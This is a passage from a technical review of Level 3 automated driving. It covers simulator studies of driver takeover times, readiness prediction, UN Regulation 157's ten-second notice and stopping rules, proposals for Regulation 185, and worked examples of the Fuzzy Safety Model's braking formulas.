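| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 2.72 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 8.3 |

The estimated maxima are close to the observed ones, so the curve seems to describe the tail fairly well. A symmetrical bell curve would have put the longest time under hard braking at about 6.1 seconds, more than two seconds too low.

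Suppose a designer sets the time budget for the hard-braking case at the average of 5.84 seconds, which includes 3.12 seconds to press the button. If every driver took exactly 3.12 seconds to press it, about 41% of them would not yet have braked, accelerated or steered when the time ran out. Covering 95% of takeovers would require 8.4 seconds, and covering 99% would require 10.3, slightly more than the UN regulation's ten. Even with 10.3 seconds, the driver would not have started to drive in time in 10,000 of every million such requests.

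The 19.5 seconds in the first row may overstate how long drivers needed to take over. The car in front held its speed, so they didn't have to act, and over half of the first inputs were presses on the accelerator. Some of the long delays probably came from drivers who had looked up, seen that all was well and were in no hurry. An experiment without a hazard can't distinguish them from drivers who still didn't understand the situation, unless it also records where they were looking.

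Faster responses didn't make up for greater urgency. Of the 360 takeovers in which the car in front braked, 12 ended in a rear-end collision. The median minimum time to collision was 1.44 seconds, so more than half of these takeovers fell below the 1.5 seconds that Peng and colleagues count as high risk. Harder braking by the car in front nearly tripled the odds of high risk, and each extra second of control time raised them by 24%. Starting with a 4-second gap instead of a 2-second gap cut the odds by about 80%. When the driver is likely to be needed soon, the car could therefore reduce the risk by dropping back first.

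The fog had no significant effect on takeover time or risk, but this is weak evidence that fog is harmless. Drivers could see for 140 metres, and the car in front was never more than about 90 metres away when the request came, so its brake lights were always visible. The analysis of takeover times also didn't separate differences between drivers from the effect of the weather, which makes a small effect harder to detect. Peng and colleagues call for tests in thicker fog.

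### Hands on the wheel, awareness and steady driving

The drivers in that experiment pressed the button after 3.12, 3.13 and 3.12 seconds in the three braking conditions. Urgency affected only the control time, so they evidently responded to the request at their own pace and worked out what was happening afterwards. A button press or hands on the wheel therefore shows that the driver has noticed the request, but not whether the driver has noticed the lorry in the next lane.

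In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of awareness with a deliberately difficult takeover. Each driver read scrolling text for about six minutes while the car followed another at 110 km/h (68 mph). Two seconds after the text stopped, the car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars were approaching from behind in the left lane. The nearer one entered the blind spot three seconds after the takeover request, so the driver had five seconds from the end of the text to spot it in the mirror.

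Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 had a collision, mostly with that nearer car. Of the 63 who avoided one, 41 stopped or slowed down a lot and let both cars pass, and 22 merged between them. Afterwards, the researchers asked all the drivers to mark the other vehicles on a diagram and say how fast each was going. Drivers who had avoided a collision remembered the scene better.

The researchers had also tested the drivers' memory, attention and coordination. The best predictor of success was spatial working memory, measured by the longest sequence of flashing squares a person could repeat. People who could repeat two more squares had 56% higher odds of avoiding a collision. Good hand-eye coordination and high annual mileage also helped. Surprisingly, people who were better at ignoring distractions did worse. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these people had ignored the road to concentrate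 on the text, and were slow to switch their attention back.

These findings about ability are tentative. No single test separated the two groups once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. They chose the final model's five measures from 32,767 possible combinations of 15 measures, and scored the model on the same 113 drivers they had used to choose it. It classified about 71% of them correctly, while guessing that everyone would succeed would have been right for about 56%. The collisions are better evidence. Eight seconds was enough time to touch the controls, but 44% of these drivers still crashed.

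A quick response can even hide the problem. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator driver who had eight seconds' notice of roadworks and braked after about one. That was an excellent takeover time, but the driver then moved into the next lane and, 9.4 seconds after taking over, hit a car approaching from behind.

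Drivers can take even longer to return to steady driving. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, measured the time from a driver's first control input until the car was clear of the hazard. Each of the 38 drivers met a pedestrian who walked into the road and a crashed or stopped car blocking a lane, both under three levels of mental load: no other task, a conversation, and a memory exercise with spoken items. With no other task, drivers took an average of 15.1 seconds to clear the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to clear the vehicle. Speed and braking also varied more with the pedestrian, whose movements kept drivers adjusting their plans.

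Conversation and the memory exercise changed these durations by less than a second on average, which was not statistically significant. This is reassuring about talking but is weak evidence about reading or playing a game, because the two tasks tested left the driver's eyes free. The simulator logged the car's movements only once a second, too rarely to detect small delays. Part of the gap between the two hazards must come from the hazards themselves, because a driver can steer round a parked car in one movement but may have to wait for a person on foot.

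### Predicting whether a driver is ready

If drivers differ this much, a car would do better to estimate its own driver's readiness than to rely on an average. Cameras can track the driver's eyes and head angle. Other sensors can detect hands on the wheel, feet near the pedals and posture. Experimenters also use wristbands and headbands to record heart rate, sweating and blood flow in the brain. A machine-learning model then checks these signals for patterns that have preceded good or bad takeovers.

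An early system by Braunagel and colleagues used the driver's gaze and activity, along with traffic complexity, to predict whether the driver was ready to take over. It was correct in 79% of cases in a simulator study with 81 people. DeepTake, a neural network from 2021, used several kinds of signal to predict whether a driver would take over, how soon and how well. Sun and colleagues report accuracies of 83 to 96% for these predictions.

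Later systems haven't clearly beaten this. Schnebelen and colleagues cite one that used pupil measurements to classify takeovers as safe or unsafe with 82% accuracy, and another that used visual and physiological data to classify them as good or bad with 84% accuracy. A different team restricted the prediction to a three-second window and got an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of only 64% for telling good control from bad. The studies used different drivers, hazards and definitions of a good takeover, so ranking the systems by these numbers would be a mistake.

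Accuracy also depends on what the system is trying to predict. For *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles*, Kazemi, Rezaei and Azarmi (2024) trained a network on video of drivers' faces to give a continuous readiness score from 1 to 5. Its average error was 0.36 points, measured against the ratings of two people who had watched 15 short clips of drivers looking at parts of the car on instruction. The network therefore learned to predict how ready a driver looks to two observers. Nobody in the clips took over control, so the study could not test whether drivers who look ready drive well.

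These signals can be misleading. Azimi and colleagues expected conversation and the memory exercise to make drivers more aroused, which normally increases sweating. Instead, the frequency of sweating bursts fell from about 4.9 with no extra task to 3.0 with conversation and 2.0 with the memory exercise. Drivers also rated the memory exercise as less demanding than supervising the car alone. Some brain measurements moved in the same unexpected direction, while heart-rate variability showed no reliable difference overall. The researchers suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is itself a strain, or that drivers neglected the extra task to watch the road. Either way, inferring from a calm body that the driver was undistracted would have been wrong here.

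Even gaze, the most obvious signal, has an uncertain status. Liang and colleagues call it ready for use in one passage and an emerging measure in another. Sun and colleagues consider eyes on the road and hands on the wheel weak indicators of a safe takeover, although carmakers routinely rely on them.

Once the driver has taken over, their own system tries to predict the next three seconds. It simulates a driver with human limitations, who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that loom up quickly and acts after a delay. Every tenth of a second, the system compares what the real driver did in the last half second with what simulated drivers with different limitations would have done. It keeps the limitations that best match the real driver and runs the simulation forward to check whether it ends in a crash.

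Sun and colleagues had 41 drivers each take over 32 times at 100 km/h, with 4 to 10 seconds' notice of roadworks. They tested the system on 200 of the takeovers that ended in a collision. The table gives the share of these collisions that each method predicted in time.

| Method | At least 0.5 s before | At least 1 s before | At least 2 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driver with updated limitations | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
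| Simulated driver without limitations | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Assuming all vehicles keep their speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

Two seconds is long enough for a car to brake or correct the steering, so this is probably the most useful advance since DeepTake. However, all 200 test cases were collisions. A system that raised an alarm in every takeover would have scored 100%, and the results don't include this system's false-alarm rate for the roughly 960 takeovers that ended safely. If false alarms made the car repeatedly take control back from competent drivers, the problem of needless interventions would return.

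When a car hands back control, wrongly predicting that the driver is ready is worse than wrongly predicting that the driver is unready. If the prediction is that the driver is unready, the car can ask earlier, slow down or keep control for longer. Schnebelen and colleagues' model, built from ability tests, predicted that 70 of their drivers would avoid a collision, but 20 of those 70 crashed.

### From the simulator to the road

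Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ a lot from those in simulators. As evidence, they compare the 2.72-second average from the literature with the 1.14-second average that Favarò and colleagues reported in 2019 for 1,143 cases from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' cases probably involved test drivers, whose job is to watch the road and be ready to intervene. If so, the comparison shows mainly that attentive people respond faster than people watching a video, and it doesn't show that simulators make drivers slow.

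The experiments probably overstate how well ordinary owners would take over. Participants know that a request will come, usually within minutes. Many are young, with an average age of 23 in the study by Sun and colleagues and 28 in the one by Azimi and colleagues, and Sun's participants also had to arrive rested and sober. Sun's drivers also got more practice, taking over 32 times in about two hours, whereas an owner might go months without an urgent request. Schnebelen and colleagues gave each driver only one critical takeover because earlier research had found that repetition reduces collisions.

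Researchers can also remove the slowest responses when they clean their data. Schnebelen and colleagues excluded five people because of technical problems or improper takeovers, which included not responding to the request at all. Azimi and colleagues excluded any trial where they couldn't identify any control input. These exclusions make sense in a study of how people take over, but a time budget exists largely for drivers who don't respond.

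Other differences work in the opposite direction. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so some participants may respond less urgently than they would on a road, or try a gap in traffic they would normally refuse. Screens convey speed and distance imperfectly, and a fixed seat gives no sensation of braking. Simulator sickness also removed five of the 35 volunteers from the fog experiment. Because these biases don't all point the same way, no single correction factor can convert takeover times measured in a simulator into times on the road.

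Comparisons between conditions probably carry over from simulators to real roads better than the absolute times do. Heavy traffic probably delays takeovers on real roads too, and an early button press probably doesn't indicate awareness there either. Collision rates carry over least well. They were 3% in Peng's braking scenarios, about 27% at Sun's roadworks and 44% with Schnebelen's hidden obstacle, and they differed mostly because the researchers chose hazards of different difficulty. None of them is an estimate of how often a takeover request on a real motorway would end in a crash.

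The slowest takeover times are the hardest to generalize from an experiment, because they depend on rare people and rare states, such as a driver who has fallen asleep or is taking a new medicine. The 540 takeovers in the fog experiment came from only 30 people, all in good health. More trials with the same 30 people would not show how the slowest driver in a thousand would respond.

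## The UN rule of ten seconds' notice and then a stop

A rule for handing back control can do without a risk score and instead fix how long the car must keep driving after it asks the driver to take over, and what it must do if nobody responds. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system that holds the car in its lane and controls its speed. The regulation covers roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and that physically separate the two directions of traffic. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), but amendments that took effect on 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph).

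The regulation deals with the case Narayanan's model leaves out, in which the software reaches its limits and a human has to resume driving. It doesn't cover interventions, because the system starts only when the driver deliberately switches it on. It also has no equivalent of Narayanan's hand-back after danger has passed.

### From the takeover request to the stop

The timing of the request depends on the reason for it. A planned event is one known in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit on the route. The car must make the request early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load that has fallen off a lorry, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the event. The same applies to a failure that prevents the car from meeting the regulation's requirements.

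| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual signal, add a sound or a vibration, and keep driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the warning and include a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin the minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| After stopping | Switch the system off and stay still until the driver acts |

Ten seconds is a minimum, so a manufacturer can allow longer. The car may slow down while it waits for the driver, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, such as when something is blocking the road.

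During the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It may briefly brake harder to rouse the driver. It must stop where the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder. A system can have a top speed above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during this manoeuvre. Other systems stop in their current lane. Afterwards, the driver can't use the system again until the engine next starts.

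After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately. The definition of "severe" is narrow and includes a loss of power, a brake failure, a sudden loss of tyre pressure and the very unlikely failure of an essential component such as an electronic control unit. A single broken sensor counts only if something else also makes the system unsafe. In SAE International's example of a failed radar, the car would normally have to use its remaining sensors to drive for another ten seconds and then stop.

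### The distances at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres a second and covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Stopping from a speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which at 4 m/s² is 36.1²/8, or 163 metres. If the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes to a stop, it must make the request at least 524 metres before a planned exit, and the whole sequence takes 19 seconds.

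| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Stop at 4 m/s² | Total | Minimum sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

The last column gives the minimum detection range the regulation allows for a car with that top speed. The totals are between three and a half and five times as long, so a car with the minimum range can guarantee full notice only of things on its map. Braking gently at 1 m/s² during the ten seconds cuts the 524 metres to 396.

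Suppose the car is doing 130 km/h and first detects a barrier closing its lane 150 metres ahead. At that speed it would reach the barrier in 4.2 seconds, so it can't wait for the driver. The regulation separately requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed the system operates at. If it starts braking immediately at 4.35 m/s², it stops just short of the barrier after 8.3 seconds, before the driver's ten seconds have run out.

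The ten seconds therefore differ from the time budget in most simulator experiments, which ends when the car reaches the hazard. In the experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues, drivers had to avoid a stationary vehicle themselves. A car that complied with the regulation would have to be able to stop behind that vehicle without help, so a driver who responded too slowly should end up in a stationary car rather than a crash.

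### Checks on the driver

The car must also monitor whether someone is there to take control. It must make a takeover request if the driver unfastens the seat belt or is out of the seat for more than a second.

The car must check that the driver is available as well as in the seat, since a seated driver could be asleep. It looks for signs such as blinking, open or closed eyes, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls. At least two of these criteria must have indicated within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If not, the car warns the driver at once, and if the driver hasn't reacted after 15 seconds, it makes a takeover request.

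Under these limits, if a driver loses consciousness just after passing the checks, the car may take 30 seconds to detect it, warn for 15, wait another 10 after the request and then brake for 9. At 130 km/h, it would carry an unconscious driver for about 64 seconds and 2.1 kilometres. That is acceptable only if the car can drive itself safely throughout. Manufacturers can use shorter intervals, and the regulation lets the car classify the driver as unavailable at any time.

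A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and moves, so they count as available. The regulation has a stricter test, called attentiveness, for when the driver takes the wheel. The driver must be looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or have their head turned mainly towards the task of driving. The test applies differently depending on how the driver takes over.

| What the driver does | What else the car requires |
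|---|---|
| Takes hold of the wheel after a request | The driver must be attentive |
| Steers against the system | The force and duration must exceed a threshold that depends partly on attentiveness |
| Holds the wheel and overrides the system with the brake or accelerator | No check of attentiveness |
| Uses the off switch | The driver must have control of the steering, for instance by holding the wheel |

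A startled driver who grabs the wheel and brakes hard therefore gets control without any check on where they are looking. The simulator driver described by Sun and colleagues, who braked after about one second and later hit a car in the next lane, could have taken over this way. The exception is reasonable because a driver who brakes may have seen something the sensors missed, but the system then checks the fastest and most alarmed drivers least. Even the attentiveness test shows only where drivers are looking, and they may need several more seconds to understand what they see.

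Once the system is off, the car may not switch automatically to another function that steers or controls speed continuously. The driver gets the whole task back, which reduces the danger of the driver assuming that the car is still steering. The car may still correct the steering for a while, with decreasing strength, and its automatic emergency braking stays on.

### When a collision is imminent

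The regulation treats danger separately from the limits of the system. It defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer avoid the collision. For a stationary obstacle, this point is *v*²/10 metres from the obstacle if the brakes act instantly, where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second. That is 130 metres, or 3.6 seconds, at 130 km/h and 28 metres, or 1.7 seconds, at 60 km/h.

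Past this point, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre. It brakes as hard as necessary, up to full capacity, and may also swerve. If the driver tries to switch the system off, the car may delay the switch-off until the danger has gone. It may also weaken or ignore any driver input that would cause an imminent collision. When the emergency is over, the system keeps driving.

High risk is thus a reason for the car to keep control. If a high risk score triggered takeover requests, the car would hand over when the driver had the least time to understand the situation. Narayanan's model, like the regulation, keeps the car in control in danger, but it has no separate test for whether the software can continue. Under the regulation, the system requests a takeover as it approaches an exit, even on an empty road where the risk is low. If another car cuts in sharply, the system may have to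 brake hard and carry on driving.

The definition also uses measurable quantities. Two manufacturers with the same speed and distance readings would calculate the same required braking, whereas Narayanan's distance score of 8 has no fixed meaning in metres or seconds.

These provisions limit the driver's autonomy by letting the car delay or suppress the driver's input. That is hard to reconcile with the regulation's introduction, which states that the driver can override the system at any time. The provisions are the closest the regulation comes to an intervention, but the conflict is narrower than in Narayanan's scenario because the car was already driving and may delay or suppress input only while a collision is imminent.

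### Drivers who take over during the stop

The driver can still take over during the minimum risk manoeuvre. If the car was doing 130 km/h and the driver responds 12 seconds after the request, it will have slowed to about 101 km/h by then. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, Karakaya's 2024 doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, examined what can go wrong in this period.

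The thesis reports four studies. In the first, people watched videos of different minimum risk manoeuvres and rated them, which showed whether drivers' intentions conflicted with the car's. The second compared cars that let drivers take over during the manoeuvre with cars that blocked them. The third tested whether a head-up display, which projects information onto the driver's view of the road, helped drivers decide what to do. The fourth took the perspective of nearby drivers, who have to cope with a car stopping on a motorway.

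Across the studies, Karakaya found that drivers often wanted a different manoeuvre from the one the car performed, and that this was the main reason they took over. This makes sense if the car is stopping in a live lane, because a driver who looks up to find it slowing among fast traffic will probably want to leave that lane.

A sudden lane change can be more dangerous than the stop. After braking for four seconds from 130 km/h, the car is doing 72 km/h. If traffic in the next lane is still doing 130, a vehicle there closes the gap by 16 metres every second. The regulation has a standard for lane changes that the car makes by itself during the stop. It should aim not to force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 m/s², and should leave a gap of at least the distance it travels in one second. Where the car hasn't first edged towards the lane marking, the calculation also allows the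 other driver 1.4 seconds to react. The required gap is then

16 × 1.4 + 16²/(2 × 3.7) + 20.1 × 1 = 77 metres.

The car would have to check this gap with its rear sensors before it moved. A driver who has just put down a book has to judge it in a mirror within a second or two. Misjudging it can cause a crash, and most of the collisions in the experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues were with a faster car in the next lane.

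One remedy is to lock the driver out until the car has stopped. SAE International's taxonomy permits this at Level 4, where a car may refuse a takeover to reduce the risk of a crash. The case for a lockout is weaker at Level 3, where the car may be stopping because something in it has failed and the driver may be able to reach a safer place. Under the UN regulation, the driver can take over during the stop, but the car may suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision.

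Karakaya concludes that the collision risk can fall under certain conditions, such as when the car supports the driver's decision with information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes. The thesis combines its results in a "Transition Protocol" for designing this phase. Another possible improvement is a car that can reach the hard shoulder and tells the driver that it is going there. If drivers take over because they dislike where the car is stopping, this should give them less reason to do so.

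### One notice period for every driver

The main advantage of the UN rule is that other people can check it. An inspector with a stopwatch can measure whether the warning escalated within four seconds and whether the car waited ten before it began to stop. Nobody can check a fuzzy output of 5.5 this way, because the number depends on the designer's curves and, when no rule fires, on the software's default. A fixed minimum is also predictable, so a driver who changes to another make of car can still rely on at least ten seconds, unless there is a severe failure.

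The car must record each takeover request with its cause, the start of any minimum risk manoeuvre, and whether the driver switched the system off with the button, the steering or a pedal. It must also record when it suppresses a driver's input. These records cover more than who had control at the moment of impact, so they give drivers some protection against unfair blame. But the recorded times need only be accurate to within one second, a large error when many drivers take over in two or three seconds. The car also doesn't have to record where the driver was looking at the moment of takeover.

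One objection is that ten seconds can't suit every driver. Based on the experiment by Peng and colleagues, slightly more than 1% of takeovers would take longer than ten seconds, even when the car in front brakes hard. The rule also sets the same minimum for a driver who had just glanced at the road and one who was asleep until the alarm, although the car's cameras may show the difference.

This objection is weaker than it seems. An alert driver can take over immediately, so a long notice period does them little harm. A slow driver can still take over while the car brakes, although it is then losing speed among other traffic. Since the regulation sets only a minimum, a manufacturer could also follow the proposal by Liang and colleagues, predict how long a particular driver will need, and add time where the road allows it. The notice would never fall below ten seconds, which limits the harm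 from an overconfident prediction.

The more serious problem is that the rule's safety depends on the stop. A car stopped in a motorway lane endangers everyone behind it, and the longer it stays there, the more drivers have to avoid it. The regulation reduces this risk by requiring faster systems to be able to change lanes, but there may be no hard shoulder or no gap in the traffic. A longer notice period would mean fewer such stops, but the car would have to keep driving for longer after recognising a limit or losing a sensor. Ten seconds is a compromise between these two dangers, and a designer would need data on both to tell whether it is the right one.

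### A broader regulation with fewer fixed numbers

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards approved rules for automated driving systems that would apply well beyond lane keeping on motorways. A formal notice dated 30 July gave countries six months to object to the binding version, Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do so, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules would come into force in roughly a month, which was too early for the binding version.

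A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template for countries such as the United States and China, which decide separately whether to adopt it. Both texts cover Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They rely less on fixed tests than on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars on the road and report serious events.

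This approach suits systems that drive in many different places, for which nobody could write down every situation in advance. But it leaves more room for disagreement about the details of a handover. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed a series of changes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises them. Among other things, the proposals would:

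- make clear that an early notice telling the user to get ready doesn't start the handover
- require stronger warnings if the user isn't responding as expected
- suspend films and other activities that the car provides when the handover starts
- make the car fall back to a safe state if the time runs out and the user isn't suitably engaged
- have the car reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and let it take full control again if the user isn't driving safely.

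The second, third and fourth proposals already have counterparts in Regulation 157. Five experienced parties want to write them into the new text, which suggests that a general duty to hand over safely is not precise enough by itself. The first proposal matters for a similar reason, because a notice period is of little use if nobody can agree when it began.

The same parties also want a better definition of "suitably engaged". A user would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls, but would not have to touch the steering wheel. The user's gaze could move between several areas relevant to driving. The user must also have responded appropriately to the handover. This last condition goes further than the attentiveness test in Regulation 157, which a driver can pass by looking at the road. However, judging whether a response is appropriate is harder than detecting a hand on the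 wheel, so the new test would bring back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules avoid.

Any changes may take years. According to the work plan listed by GlobalAutoRegs, intermediate drafts of amendments to both texts are due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

### Level 3 cars on the market

Regulation 157 made it possible to sell such cars, but they are still uncommon. Honda introduced a Level 3 system called Traffic Jam Pilot in Japan, where such systems must be able to stop safely by themselves. Mercedes-Benz received German approval for its traffic-jam system under the UN regulation in 2021, but stopped offering the system in January 2026. Mercedes-Benz already had approval, so legal barriers can't have been the whole reason. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise remain at Level 2.

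The requirements for Level 3 give manufacturers a reason to prefer Level 2. A Level 3 car has to keep driving for ten seconds after most failures, stop without help, monitor the driver and record every change of control. The manufacturer must pay for all this even if the system works only in traffic jams. At Level 2 the driver is the backup. Under the driver-assistance rules published on EUR-Lex, these systems never replace the driver, who remains responsible for controlling the car. A buyer may also see little difference between a Level 2 car that steers itself on most motorways and a Level 3 car that lets them look away only in traffic jams.

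Forecasts made before Mercedes-Benz withdrew were optimistic but very uncertain. Karakaya cites 2023 estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that cars with Level 3 automation or higher would make up 4% to 20% of sales by 2030 and 17% to 57% by 2035.

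## The fuzzy braking model inside the UN regulation

Regulation 157 contains the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) developed to work out when a careful driver would brake, and how hard. The FSM doesn't decide who should drive, but it is relevant here because it calculates fuzzy risk from distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, and researchers have tested it on recorded traffic.

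The regulation requires an automated car to avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex uses a computer model of a human driver to determine which collisions are preventable. An engineer simulates a traffic scenario with the model driving the car. If the model avoids the collision, the scenario counts as preventable and a real automated car should avoid the collision too; otherwise, the scenario counts as unpreventable.

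The annex covers three scenarios. In a cut-in, a car from the next lane moves in front. In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one. In the third, the car ahead brakes suddenly.

The annex describes two simulated drivers. "Performance model 1", which researchers call the competent and careful driver model, responds only to emergencies. "Performance model 2" is the FSM, which also brakes gently beforehand. The annex allows guidance to come from either model but does not specify which one prevails when they disagree.

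### The sideways check

In a cut-in, the FSM first checks whether the two cars could meet at all. The other car must be ahead, slower and moving sideways towards the model's lane. It must also arrive before the model's car has gone past:

sideways gap / sideways speed < (gap ahead + length of both cars) / closing speed + 0.1 s.

The left side is the time the other car needs to cross the space between the two cars. The right side is the time the model's car needs to overtake it completely, plus a small margin. If the other car needs longer than that, braking is unnecessary and could cause a collision by keeping the model's car alongside.

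Suppose the model's car is doing 30 m/s (67 mph) and the other 20 m/s (45 mph). The other car is 90 metres ahead in the next lane, with a sideways gap of 1.6 metres, and each car is 4.5 metres long. The right side is 99/10 + 0.1 = 10 seconds, so any sideways speed above 0.16 m/s passes the check. A car wandering within its own lane could briefly move that fast.

For cut-outs and sudden braking, the model skips this check because the cars are already in the same lane.

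### Two measures of risk

The model then calculates two memberships. The Proactive Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (PFS) measures how badly things would go if the other car made an emergency stop. With *u* as the speed of the model's car and *v* as the speed of the other, it uses two distances:

safe = 0.75*u* + *u*²/(2 × 4) − *v*²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe = 0.75*u* + *u*²/(2 × 6) − *v*²/(2 × 7).

The first term is the distance the model's car covers during a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. The second is its stopping distance, at a comfortable 4 m/s² in the first formula and a maximum of 6 m/s² in the second. The third is the distance the other car needs to stop at 7 m/s², and the final 2 metres is the gap that should remain when both have stopped. If *d* is the present gap, then between the two limits

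PFS = (*d* − 2 − safe) / (unsafe − safe).

PFS is 0 when comfortable braking would be enough and 1 when even maximum braking would barely do.

The Critical Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metric (CFS) measures a more immediate danger. It assumes that the other car holds its speed, so the model's car only has to slow down to match it. If the model's car isn't accelerating or braking, the two distances are

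safe = 0.75(*u* − *v*) + (*u* − *v*)²/(2 × 4)

unsafe = 0.75(*u* − *v*) + (*u* − *v*)²/(2 × 6),

and CFS = (*d* − safe) / (unsafe − safe) between them. If the model's car is already changing speed, the full formula projects its speed to the end of the reaction time.

The two metrics then set the braking, in m/s²:

- If CFS is 0, braking = 4 × PFS.
- If CFS is above 0, braking = 4 + 2 × CFS.

The braking starts after the reaction time and builds up at 12.65 m/s³, so it takes about half a second to reach the maximum.

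This use of fuzzy logic is so simple that a sceptic could call it linear interpolation. The first line has the same effect as two rules, "if the gap is unsafe, brake at 4" and "if the gap is safe, don't brake", with each output weighted by its membership. The model has no output curves to clip and no centroid to calculate, so it avoids the default verdicts and flattened outputs of Narayanan's model.

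### An example at 30 metres a second

For the same two cars, the PFS distances are 22.5 + 112.5 − 28.6 + 2 = 108.4 metres and 22.5 + 75 − 28.6 = 68.9 metres. At a gap of 90 metres,

PFS = (90 − 2 − 108.4) / (68.9 − 108.4) = 0.52.

The CFS distances are 7.5 + 12.5 = 20 metres and 7.5 + 8.3 = 15.8 metres. At 90 metres, CFS is 0, so the model brakes at 4 × 0.52 = 2.1 m/s². At 18 metres, CFS is (18 − 20) / (15.8 − 20) = 0.48, and the model brakes at 5.0 m/s².

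| Gap | PFS | CFS | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 m | 0.26 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 90 m | 0.52 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 80 m | 0.77 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 21 to 70 m | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 18 m | 1 | 0.48 | 5.0 |
| 15 m | 1 | 1 | 6.0 |

The response is gradual here, as expected of fuzzy logic. If the danger first arises at 18 metres, the model's car closes 7.5 metres before it reacts. It then needs another 10.6 metres to match the other car's speed, even at maximum braking, because the brakes take time to build up. The total is 18.1 metres, so the cars touch. A CFS of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean that the collision is about half avoidable. The CFS formula leaves out the build-up time, so it understates the danger slightly.

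The response isn't always gradual, either. If the obstacle is stationary, assuming that it makes an emergency stop is the same as assuming that it keeps its speed, so the two metrics nearly coincide. At 30 m/s, CFS rises above 0 at 135 metres, where PFS has only reached 0.1, so the requested braking jumps from 0.4 to 4 m/s². The build-up limit spreads the jump over about a third of a second, but the gentle, anticipatory braking has almost disappeared.

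The printed formulas also have two oddities, both with small effects. PFS counts the 2-metre standstill gap twice at the safe end of its range, which raises the braking at 90 metres from 1.97 to 2.07 m/s². For cases where the model's car is already braking enough to match the other car's speed within the reaction time, the CFS formula lacks a minus sign that the JRC's own version has, so the distance comes out negative instead of positive. The effect is at most about a metre. Anyone can check both oddities against the JRC's open software.

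### Four models on motorway traffic

The JRC's main evidence comes from *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022), which compares the FSM with three other models.

In the competent and careful driver model, the driver waits until the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and then decelerates at 7.6 m/s².

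Another model comes from the regulation's own rule on cut-ins, which requires the car to avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than the closing speed divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. The last model is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a framework from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye. Like PFS, it uses both cars' speeds to calculate a safe distance, but it brakes hard as soon as the gap is too short.

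In the example of 30 and 20 m/s, these models respond at very different distances, assuming that the sideways conditions hold.

| Model | Responds below a gap of | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| FSM, with the regulation's values | 110 m | gradual, up to 6 m/s² |
| RSS | 77 m | at least 6 m/s² at once |
| Competent and careful driver | 20 m | 7.6 m/s² |
| The regulation's cut-in rule | 12 m | 6 m/s² |

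Mattas and colleagues tested the models on drone recordings of German motorways near Cologne. They picked out 99 severe cut-ins, in which the time to collision fell to 5 seconds or less. No recorded driver crashed, so a good model should classify all 99 as preventable, as the FSM and RSS did. The competent and careful driver model crashed in 9, and the cut-in rule in 14. In the cases these two models failed, the human driver never braked harder than 3 m/s². The drivers had avoided these collisions by slowing down early, which a model that brakes only in an emergency can't do.

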